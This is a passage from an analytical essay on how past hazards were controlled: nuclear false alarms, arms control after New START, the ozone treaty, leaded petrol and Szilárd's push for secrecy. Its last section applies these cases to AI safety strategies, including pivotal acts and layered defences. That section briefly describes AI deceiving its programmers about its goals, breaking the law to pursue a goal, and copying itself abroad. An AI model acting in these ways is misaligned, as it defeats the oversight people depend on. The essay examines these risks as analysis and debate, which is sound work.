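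Petrov could not launch anything himself. He decided only what to report, and the recipients of his report would have had to persuade the general staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to retaliate within minutes. Ground radars would have detected no missiles. When Petrov received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations insisted that a decision to launch could never have rested on one warning system. Russian diplomats had an interest in saying this, but Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has also doubted that the Soviet leadership would have acted on the satellite warning alone. Yury Votintsev, the general in charge of missile defence at the time, confirmed in the 1990s that the false alarm had happened, but the rest of the story comes mainly from Petrov's own account.

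American warning systems also failed. In November 1979 a training tape made the computers at the air defence headquarters in Colorado display a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused a similar false alarm. In each case officers, none of whom became famous, checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert. These incidents suggest that routine checks usually catch false alarms, although checks that have worked a handful of times could still fail.

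Petrov could deserve enormous credit even if war was unlikely without his judgement. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that another officer would have reported the attack as real, and a 2 percent chance that the leadership would then have launched. In that case, Petrov removed a 1 percent risk of nuclear war. If such a war would have killed 200 million people, his judgement saved two million lives on average. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the right ones.

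Engineers reduced the risk of an accident. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at a nuclear weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. Over the following decades he and his colleagues designed stronger safety devices, and the United States fitted many of its weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorized use. Counts of warheads or treaties don't include these measures. Their effect is as hard to measure as that of deterrence, the fear of retaliation, which many strategists consider the main reason for the long absence of nuclear war.

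### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*, President Donald Trump declined and said he wanted a broader agreement that included China.

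Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. When the six months were up, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), reported that no such discussion was taking place. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

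Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China sees little reason to accept limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at over 5,000 each. The three leaders also declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Reagan and Gorbachev had said the same 41 years earlier. They followed their statement with a treaty two years later.

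The number of warheads available for use was already rising before New START ended. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that it rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, by 141 to 9,745. The world total fell by 144 because it also includes retired warheads, which Russia and the United States are still dismantling. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks arsenals, says all nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their weapons in 2025. It expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon, at which point the total will start to rise for the first time since the 1980s.

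Some of the gains are harder to undo than others. Russia cannot get back the uranium that American power stations have burned, and rebuilding an arsenal of 70,000 warheads would take decades. But Russia and the United States could put stored warheads back on existing missiles much sooner than they could build new ones. Regular inspections, which took from 1958 to 1987 to establish, ended within a few years.

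The NPT remains in force, but its members are finding it harder to agree. They hold a conference to review it about every five years, and the one in New York in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers agreed on little else, but they worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. The next conference is in 2031.

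A failed conference doesn't change any country's legal obligations, and most members said they still supported the treaty. The attacks on Iran may matter more, because countries join partly in the belief that inspections will protect them from suspicion. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited in return for a promise that Russia would respect its borders, and Russia has since invaded it twice. Governments that gave up nuclear weapons because they judged them not worth having can reverse that decision, and several now have new reasons to consider doing so.

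### Three outcomes with different causes

A few leaders were responsible for most of the fall in the number of warheads. Gorbachev was the least replaceable. Bush's decision in 1991 made cuts happen several years sooner, though they would probably have happened anyway. Protesters and scientists made agreement easier, and engineers dismantled the warheads, but these groups had not been able to stop the total from rising before Gorbachev took power.

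Dispersed contributions explain the small number of nuclear states much better. Dozens of governments separately decided against the bomb, for reasons ranging from trade to the cost of a weapons programme. American pressure stopped a few of the others, and inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) helped to expose them. The NPT was useful, but there would probably have been far fewer than 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s even without it.

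Deterrence, cautious leaders, careful officers, safety engineers and luck all helped prevent nuclear war. Nobody can say how much each contributed. Arkhipov and Petrov both made good decisions under great pressure, but the evidence is too weak to say that either prevented a war.

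## When do many small efforts suffice, and when is a decisive move needed?

Individual leaders mattered far more in cutting nuclear warheads than in keeping the number of nuclear states small. Both outcomes concern the same weapon, so the technology alone cannot explain the difference. Leaders' importance differed partly because separate efforts combine in different ways.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

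Suppose three countries work on the same danger, and their efforts are worth 8, 5 and 1. If the efforts add up, as when each country cuts its share of a pollutant, safety is 14. If the weakest effort sets the level, as when each country maintains one stretch of a sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point, safety is 1. If the best effort sets the level, as when each country looks for a vaccine and everyone uses the best one, safety is 8.

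Each of these is an aggregation rule, a way of combining separate efforts into a level of safety. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped provide it, add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed how much changes under the other two rules. The table shows the level of safety when a donor pays for 4 more units of effort in one of the three countries.

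| Efforts | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5 and 1 (no help) | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| 12, 5 and 1 (help for the strongest) | 18 | 1 | 12 |
| 8, 9 and 1 (help for the middle one) | 18 | 1 | 9 |
| 8, 5 and 5 (help for the weakest) | 18 | 5 | 8 |

If efforts add up, a donor can help anyone, and many small donors can achieve as much as one large one. Under the weakest-link rule, the result depends on the country doing least, so money that doesn't reach that country is wasted. Under the best-shot rule, only the best effort counts, so the others end up adding nothing, although nobody may have known in advance which laboratory would succeed.

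The rule also affects how much people are willing to do. Someone who slacks off at a weakest link makes everyone less safe, including themselves, whereas under the best-shot rule each person can hope somebody else will do the work. Hirshleifer therefore expected the shortfall in voluntary effort to be smallest with weakest links and largest with best shots. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong experimental support for this.

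But a country can want to do its part and still be unable to. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, discusses this problem in the first chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His clearest example of a weakest link is disease eradication, which fails if the disease survives in even one country. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it would have, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, the campaign nearly failed, partly because some poor countries could not afford their share and richer ones gave little more than they had to.

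Large numbers make this worse. If each of five countries has a 99 percent chance of doing its part, the chance that all five do so is 95 percent. With 190 countries, it is 15 percent.

### Several rules in one case

All three rules apply somewhere in each of the four histories.

| Case | Efforts add up | The weakest sets the level | The best sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Doctors' reports of side effects | Clean ingredients at every stage of production | Discovering that a drug causes birth defects |
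| Cars | Safer roads, vehicles and driving | The anchor, strap and buckle of a seat belt | Designing a belt that people will wear |
| Ozone layer | Cuts in CFC emissions | Decisions that need every government's consent | Finding a way to clean circuit boards without CFCs |
| Nuclear weapons | Dismantling warheads | Restraint by every nuclear-armed state | Catching a false alarm |

When factories in China secretly made CFC-11, the ozone layer recovered more slowly, but other countries' cuts still helped. If one of the nine nuclear-armed states starts a nuclear war, restraint by the other eight cannot make up for it.

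Within a single state's chain of command, however, one good check may be enough, because a false alarm leads to an attack only if every check fails. This is why defence in depth works. If three independent checks each miss one false alarm in ten, all three will miss the same one only once in a thousand false alarms. But checks that rely on the same faulty satellite can all fail at once, so three of them may still miss one in ten.

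Many small efforts do not always suffice, even when they add up, as the case of the ozone layer shows. Barrett points out that all countries may gain from a complete ban on CFCs, yet each may prefer that the others stop while it goes on using some. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions and payments to poorer countries changed these incentives. Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol. Greenhouse gas emissions add up too, but that treaty gave countries little reason to join or comply.

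Unlike the three efforts in the example, a law or treaty changes how large the efforts are. Requiring every country to contribute at least 5 turns 8, 5 and 1 into 8, 5 and 5. Whether someone needs to impose this requirement depends on whether the third country would have contributed that much anyway, which cannot be inferred from the aggregation rule.

### Why policy stands still and then jumps

Even when most people agree that a rule is necessary, governments often do nothing for years and then act suddenly. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. They argue that it happens because politicians can deal seriously with only a few problems at a time, and do too little about the rest while mistakes and complaints pile up. When a neglected problem finally gets their attention, they may make a much larger change than it would have needed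 earlier.

Their main evidence comes from budgets. *Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) presents almost 4,000 annual changes in about 60 categories of American federal spending between 1947 and 2008. Most lie between a cut of 5 percent and a rise of 15 percent, but a surprising number are enormous, including increases of more than 150 percent. A bell curve would have more medium-sized changes and hardly any this extreme. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found a similar pattern in many Western democracies.

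There is some doubt about how regular the pattern is. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warned in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that a kind of graph researchers often use to identify the mathematical form of such distributions can mislead. This weakens the claim that budget changes follow a mathematical law, but far too many of them are tiny or huge to fit a bell curve.

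Baumgartner adds that defenders of an existing policy normally have an advantage, because they can say that it has worked over time and that change is risky. They lose this advantage when the policy has visibly failed and a credible alternative exists. The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide had this effect, because they made it hard to keep arguing that the FDA should act only once a poisonous drug was on sale.

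John Kingdon called such a moment, when problems, solutions and political mood come together, a policy window. His account helps explain who benefits from one. Advocates can rarely open a window, but they can have a proposal ready and spend years getting officials used to the idea. Estes Kefauver, for example, had put the efficacy rule in a bill before thalidomide became front-page news. The rule's adoption depended on that preparation, which would have achieved much less without the window.

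As with Birkland's focusing events, though, people usually recognise a policy window only afterwards, so the theory is of limited use to someone deciding whether to wait for one.

### The case for small steps

Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, doubted that officials could plan large changes well. To make inflation policy thoroughly, for example, an administrator would have to rank every relevant goal, from full employment to protecting small savings, then list every possible policy and work out which combination served those goals best. Nobody has the time or knowledge for this. Lindblom thought that officials in practice compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, and that they are often right to do so. A small step needs less prediction, and if it goes wrong, officials can see the result and correct it.

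Twenty years later, Lindblom argued that a quick succession of small steps can transform a policy faster than a rare large reform. For example, raising a budget by 8 percent every year for ten years will more than double it, while a single 50 percent increase in the same decade will not.

Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, looked for such sequences in American federal spending from 1947 to 2014. They divided 3,699 annual changes into 1,043 runs in which spending kept moving in one direction, ignoring one-year reversals that were made up the following year. Almost 65 percent of the changes belonged to runs of at least four years. Among runs of growth, the typical annual increase was 6.8 percent in these long runs and 12.1 percent in shorter ones. But spending typically rose 112 percent over the whole of a long run, and 31 percent over a short one.

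This supports Lindblom's point that small changes in a constant direction add up. However, the long runs contained just as high a proportion of extreme changes as the short ones. Six of the 202 long growing runs accounted for half of that group's total percentage growth, and all six included at least one big jump. On this evidence, the largest changes in spending came from sudden jumps in programmes that also kept growing for years.

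The result depends partly on measuring growth in percentages, which favours programmes that began very small. Housing assistance grew the most, from $326 million in 1954 to almost $147 billion in 1975, with most of the increase in the last two years. Much of that jump probably came from a new programme in which Congress approved rent subsidies many years ahead and the budget recorded the whole commitment at once. Government spending is also a poor guide to how safe people are.

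Gradual change can also happen without any increase in spending. *Explaining Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) describes four ways in which institutions can be transformed without a visible break. New rules may slowly replace old ones, or officials may add new rules to the old ones, as NHTSA did with car safety standards. Officials may also use an old rule for a new purpose, as the FDA did when it began weighing benefits under a law about safety. Or a rule can stay the same while its effect changes, as with the Montreal Protocol's exemption for chemicals used as factory ingredients, which now matters much more than the negotiators expected.

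Steady adjustment may make a sudden, large change unnecessary. Segal and Baumgartner cite Grace Skogstad's research on farm policy in the 1990s, which found that gradual reform helped Europe's farm support system survive, while the more rigid American system was eventually overturned. They think such well-judged adjustment is unusual, because politicians usually do too little even when they keep moving in the right direction.

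### Five conditions that seem to matter

Lindblom defends small steps on the assumption that officials find out fairly soon whether a step has worked. With cars they do, because thousands of crashes every year show whether a new device saves lives. Engineers can correct a design many times in two decades if results appear after one year, but only once if results take twenty years. Slow feedback therefore favours a large precaution at the start, although it also makes it harder to know which precaution to take.

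Whether people can reverse the harm matters just as much. A manufacturer can withdraw a drug, but that does not help a child born without arms. CFC-12 stays in the air for about a century, so waiting for certainty would have committed people to decades of further damage. Small steps are reasonable when mistakes can be undone, but when they cannot, somebody needs the power to stop the activity before it starts, as the FDA has had since 1938.

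The number of producers affects whether anyone can make a decisive move. An agreement that bound DuPont and a few other large companies covered much of the world's supply of CFCs, but no single company could make tens of millions of Americans fasten their seat belts. Governments can also enforce an agreement more easily when it has few members. Barrett explains that two countries sharing a polluted lake can each credibly threaten to stop cleaning it if the other stops. In a treaty with a hundred members, stopping the clean-up to punish one cheat may hurt the other members too much for the threat to be believable.

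Substitutes reduce the need for a law, especially when they are cheap. Roll-on deodorants, for example, were a cheap replacement for CFC sprays, so small voluntary efforts could achieve a lot. An expensive substitute, such as a new coolant for refrigerators, may still need a decisive rule to create a market for it.

The last condition is a body that can tighten the rules later. The 1987 ozone agreement and the first 20 car safety standards were modest, but both came with a procedure for adding to them. Such a procedure allows a first decision to be decisive even if its initial rules are inadequate. It also makes use of the work of many separate contributors, because each new measurement or invention can lead to a stricter rule. New START had nothing comparable to keep its limits in force after it expired.

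Small steps are least likely to suffice when feedback is slow and harm is irreversible, which often occur together. These conditions also make a decisive move politically harder, because there may be no visible disaster to discredit the existing policy until most of the harm has happened.

### Leaded petrol and the Baruch Plan

These conditions come from four histories that mostly turned out well, which creates selection bias, a distortion caused by leaving out certain kinds of cases. For example, even if every success involved only a few producers, that would be little evidence that having few producers helps unless failures usually involved many. Two failures provide at least a rough check.

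In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. Newspapers reported the poisonings widely, and New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales in 1925. At a conference called by the Surgeon General, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that lead from exhausts could slowly poison the public.

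A committee of experts then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers. After a few months it reported no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. The committee wanted the government to keep studying the question, but the industry paid for most of the research over the next forty years. The United States did not begin removing lead from petrol until the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

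The 1924 scandal had nearly everything that is supposed to turn a disaster into regulation: deaths, alarming headlines, respected critics and a national inquiry. But the deaths drew attention to the danger inside factories, which companies could reduce with better ventilation. A study lasting a few months was badly suited to finding harm that builds up over years, and no federal agency had the power to keep the fuel off the market during a longer one.

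The Baruch Plan failed in a different way. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the weapons before agreeing on controls, and it refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

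Historians disagree about whether any American offer could have succeeded, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The plan addressed a real weakest-link problem, since one country outside the system could have threatened all the others. Its failure is a warning against assuming that a decisive move is available whenever a problem seems to need one. Later agreements had much more modest aims and achieved them, but that does not prove that a smaller proposal would have worked in 1946.

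The table compares the two failures with the four main cases.

| Case | Producers | Substitute | Feedback | Harm reversible? | Body able to tighten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines after 1938 | Many companies | Often | Mixed | Rarely, for the injured | FDA |
| Cars after 1966 | A few large carmakers | Safer designs | Fast | No, for victims | Federal safety agency |
| Ozone layer after 1987 | A few large companies | For some uses | Slow | Over many decades | Meetings of treaty members |
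| Nuclear weapons after 1968 | Five states, later nine | None | Very little | No | None with power over nuclear states |
| Leaded petrol in 1925 | One main seller | Alcohol blends, at a higher price | Very slow | Only partly | None |
| Baruch Plan in 1946 | One state | None | Very little | No | Only if the plan succeeded |

Both failures involved very few producers, so having few producers is clearly not enough for success. A lone producer may be easy to regulate, but it also has the most to lose and may be powerful enough to resist. An available substitute did not protect the public from leaded petrol either. The most striking difference, shown in the last column, is that the three clearest successes had a body that could tighten the rules, while neither failure did.

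That fits the idea that such a body matters, but the body may also be partly a result of success, because governments that can agree to set up a strong regulator probably already agree on much else. Six cases are far too few to separate the effects of five conditions, and the choice of failures is as open to bias as the choice of successes.

### Acting before the danger exists

In all these cases except the Baruch Plan, serious efforts at control began after the hazard was in wide use. The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd tried to start much earlier, patenting the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) reports that the British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Katja Grace later studied Szilárd's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research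 Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), he may have wanted either to hide the idea or to interest the armed forces in it, and the patent did neither.

His attempts to persuade other scientists had more effect. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs them from letters and interviews. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilárd wanted physicists to hide any evidence that it released neutrons, which could keep a chain reaction going. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to delay publication if the majority wanted it. At the end of March, Szilárd and his friends proposed that laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark submit their papers to journals to establish who was first, but delay printing and share the results privately.

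Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival American group promised to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, feared losing credit and money for their research, and had seen a news report wrongly saying that an American group had already published the same discovery. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments to the possibility of nuclear energy.

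Secrecy follows the weakest-link rule, since one published paper can reveal what every other laboratory is withholding. Szilárd failed even though almost everyone agreed with him. He also had no way to compensate the French team for staying silent, although he later suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications.

Szilárd had more success in 1940, when he held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a Princeton physicist, Louis Turner, to delay a paper that pointed towards plutonium. After Szilárd pressed for secrecy, a Columbia administrator asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. By that summer another physicist, Gregory Breit, had organised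 a committee, without government involvement, to review American papers on fission before publication.

Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German officials knew impurities might explain their result but considered sufficiently pure carbon too expensive, which would make keeping the figure secret less important. Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but may have made little difference because that project was far behind for other reasons. Szilárd's best-known act, the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that he wrote with Albert Einstein, led to a government committee on uranium, but MIRI reports that this committee does not seem to have caused the American programme to speed up later.

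For *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, which studies history for evidence about the future of AI, looked for other people who had acted as early as Szilárd. He sought attempts to deal with a severe, unfamiliar problem at least ten years ahead, without much scientific support or feedback. He spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, and 10 to 20 hours in total. Six cases seemed worth a closer look, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and early warnings about antibiotic resistance, but none was as clear an example as Szilárd's work.

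Most of the cases fell short because the people involved got more feedback than expected. Even Switzerland, which prepared mountain defences against an invasion that never came, could learn from other countries' wars. Korzekwa suggested two explanations: useful feedback is common even when people expect none, or AI is an unusual problem.

We cannot decide between them from such a short search. One person gave all the ratings, which were so uncertain that over half of the cases might have scored higher than Szilárd's after more research. The leads came from internet searches, colleagues and a reward for suggestions, so the search likely missed early efforts that failed and left little trace. The ratings also measure how far-sighted an action was, not what it achieved.

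Leaded petrol shows how easily such a search can miss a relevant case. AI Impacts considered it only through Clair Patterson, a geochemist who campaigned against lead from the 1960s, and ruled him out because the problem already existed by then. Henderson and Hamilton had warned about leaded petrol in 1925, about fifty years before the United States began to remove lead from petrol.

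## Which plans for AI safety rely on each reading of history?

People who plan for AI safety mostly agree about what happened with cars, CFCs and nuclear weapons, but they disagree about how AI is likely to fail. Those who expect a failure that nobody survives, and think any one of many developers could cause it, will want a move that stops every developer. Others expect serious but survivable failures, so they can hope for the kind of slow correction that made driving safer.

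### One act to stop everyone else

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known case for a decisive act. He believes that a capable enough artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve it if they had a century and unlimited attempts, which is how engineers usually solve hard problems. But no one would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone, so the first system capable of causing one has to be aligned.

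He also assumes that dangerous AI will not stay in a few hands, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. A cautious company that builds only a weak, harmless system therefore achieves little, because a less cautious company will soon build a dangerous one.

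Partial measures look hopeless from this point of view because small risks add up over many projects. Suppose each new AGI project has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that all of them turn out safely is 60 percent for ten projects and 8 percent for fifty. If better methods halve the risk of each project, the chance for fifty projects rises only to 28 percent. But if the methods keep improving, so that the risk starts at 5 percent and falls by a fifth with each project, the chance that none ends in catastrophe never drops below about 78 percent, however many projects there are.

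Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt that the risk will fall so steadily. Researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to be dangerous, and some problems may not appear in those. For example, a system may not try to deceive its programmers about its goals until it is capable enough to benefit from doing so.

He concludes that whoever first builds an aligned AGI must use it for a pivotal act, a single large action that takes the world out of danger, in this case by preventing anyone else from building an unsafe AGI. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI developers depend on. He doesn't recommend this but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and he says the real candidates are too far outside acceptable politics. He also argues that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, because anything able to stop every other developer is itself dangerous.

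Yudkowsky's argument uses little history, and his allies approve. Rob Bensinger, then a colleague at MIRI, argued that AGI is too new for past events to be much of a guide to it. A rule of thumb that heroic acts rarely matter doesn't help anyone foresee the exceptions. That is reasonable, but history can still help us judge whether a pivotal act, which would have to stop every rival for good, is feasible. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, and Iran soon replaced them.

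The early nuclear age is a closer parallel. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell for a time favoured threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. The American government made no such threat, other countries built bombs, and there has been no nuclear war. This is weak evidence against the claim that a first developer must stop all the others, because luck may explain much of why there has been no war.

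### A process in place of an act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that humanity needs to change course but objected to leaving the change to one company. In two essays from 2022, he argued that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out.

A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people willing to take part. Other organisations will distrust it and refuse to cooperate. As it grows, its employees will start to distrust one another, and its managers may wonder whether someone will leave with a copy of the AI and use it against them. If the company builds a powerful system, it will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop it. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their safety, so they will race harder and take more risks.

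Critch also pointed out that even if AGI is dangerous and someone will eventually build an unsafe one, the first developer does not necessarily have to destroy everyone else's hardware. Well before it has an AGI, the developer will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show influential outsiders. Those outsiders can then support regulation they would previously have thought unnecessary.

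Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions together bring about the same change of course. He gave the hypothetical example of a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could disable computers running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several governments and companies each designed, built and installed parts of it. Critch admitted that such a process would require solving many difficult coordination problems and might not succeed.

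Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to a country that refused to take part. He said he had talked about burning chips to be frank about how frightening any such plan would be, and that a vague plan only sounds gentler. When Critch suggested that governments should develop emergency means of disabling AI hardware, Yudkowsky told him to get a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, first. Yudkowsky thought banning that research would be vastly simpler.

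He was right that Critch had not described a workable process, but he had offered only a placeholder for his own pivotal act. Critch's point about intentions also holds whether or not a process is available. Bensinger replied to this point that a plan can be safe in the sense of causing no harm itself, while doing nothing to prevent harm from elsewhere. His example was the FDA's restrictions on COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but left people without tests they needed.

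The ozone treaty is the best historical support for Critch's view. Governments, chemists and companies changed an entire industry, although nobody in 1987 could have specified each step. The attempt by Leó Szilárd and his friends to keep fission research secret is evidence against his view, because one refusal in Paris defeated it even though almost everyone else agreed to cooperate. A distributed process works much better when participants' efforts add up than when a single holdout can undo them.

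### Steering without a turning point

Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment and complex systems, would prefer to drop the term "pivotal act". He thinks it makes people look for heroic solutions and divides actions too sharply into those that save the world and those that don't count. He expects most safety to come from what he calls steering forces, which can include profit, professional culture, and the usefulness of a good theory or tool. For example, developers may work on alignment partly because customers want AI that does what they ask. Kulveit does not think this force is enough by itself, but he thinks such forces together could become strong enough without any major event, or at least without one that anybody recognised as important at the time.

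His example is a nuclear power plant. Engineers make plants safe by improving many of their parts and relying on defence in depth. They don't count on heroics, though firefighters might prevent a meltdown by bringing emergency cooling, and armed police could in principle have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor.

Bensinger replied that whether change comes smoothly depends on the technology, so general experience with complicated systems is little help. He expects AGI to arrive as a powerful invention, not as a slightly better version of earlier AI, and thinks the response will have to be fast too. Kulveit put the chance that a planned pivotal act would turn out to be the solution at about 2 to 5 percent, and Bensinger gave roughly the same odds for a pivotal process, though neither derived the number from data.

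American car safety supports Kulveit fairly well. In the 1960s carmakers introduced many improvements before the government formally proposed to require them. The seat belt laws of the 1980s are a partial exception, since they caused an abrupt improvement that advertising had failed to produce. Leaded petrol is stronger evidence against relying on commercial pressure, because the profit motive favoured the harmful product for decades. Anyone who hopes to make AI safe by steering needs to explain why commercial pressure will favour safety even when failures are hard to see.

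### Many layers of protection

In an essay on The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford credits the end of great city fires to many different improvements and applies that lesson to AI. He wants people to accept every idea that makes AI somewhat safer, and he criticises those in AI safety who dismiss any idea that would not withstand the most powerful AI imaginable.

Crawford also gives the best argument for that all-or-nothing attitude. People who have done what they can are easily persuaded that it is enough. Weaknesses often stay hidden until a disaster exposes them, and the disaster may be too great for anyone to learn from. Crawford still calls the attitude "counterproductive" and uses the historical record to argue against it.

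But the record of fires makes the objection stronger than Crawford allows. The essay lists fires in Boston in 1711, 1760, 1787 and 1872, and in New York in 1776, 1835 and 1845. Cities learned to prevent fires because they, or at least other cities, survived earlier ones. The record is therefore good evidence that many layers of protection work where people have repeated chances to correct them, but it provides little evidence about a hazard that allows only one mistake.

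One idea in Crawford's account could help even then. Building in brick and concrete protects against fire more reliably than trying to prevent every spark, because a single spark can start a fire wherever there is fuel. Making power grids and laboratories hard for any person or AI to misuse might work in a similar way.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and three co-authors turned the idea of layers into a research programme in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They want researchers to make AI systems withstand unusual situations and attacks, detect misuse and unexpected behaviour, and give systems goals that reflect human values. They also want AI to help with wider dangers, such as cyberattacks on the organisations that run it. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika draw on methods from other hazardous industries and advise researchers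 to favour work that improves safety without also making AI more capable. On this view, safety requires continuing work, just as a drug regulator must keep inspecting factories after approving a medicine.

Bensinger did not object to the four lines of research and thought a pivotal act would need all of them. But he asked how the process would end, because if chips and methods keep improving, somebody will eventually be able to train a world-ending AGI on a home computer. Defenders of continuing safety work reply that governments and large companies will have stronger AI by then, and can use it to detect a dangerous system and cut off its resources. That would work only if the stronger AI is safe and defence is not much harder than attack.

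A past hazard for which many precautions all failed at once would be evidence against the layered approach. The four cases include near misses of this kind. In 1961, for example, a single switch kept an American nuclear bomb from exploding. None of the cases includes a global catastrophe, but such a catastrophe might have left nobody to record it.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will create such a hazard. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes inventing better AI methods from the slower process of turning them into products and getting organisations to use them. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories had to be redesigned around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, which would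 give people time to keep control.

They add that companies will not hand important decisions to an AI until it has performed well on less important ones. An AI that broke the law to fetch paperclips as fast as possible would soon be switched off. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. They would therefore put most defences outside the AI model. For example, email filters and secure browsers can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

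They say that AI accidents resemble accidents at nuclear power stations, where the damage is mostly local and public anger holds the industry back. There was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. The comparison fits a faulty medical system in one country's hospitals, but not an AI that can copy itself abroad or attack foreign computers.

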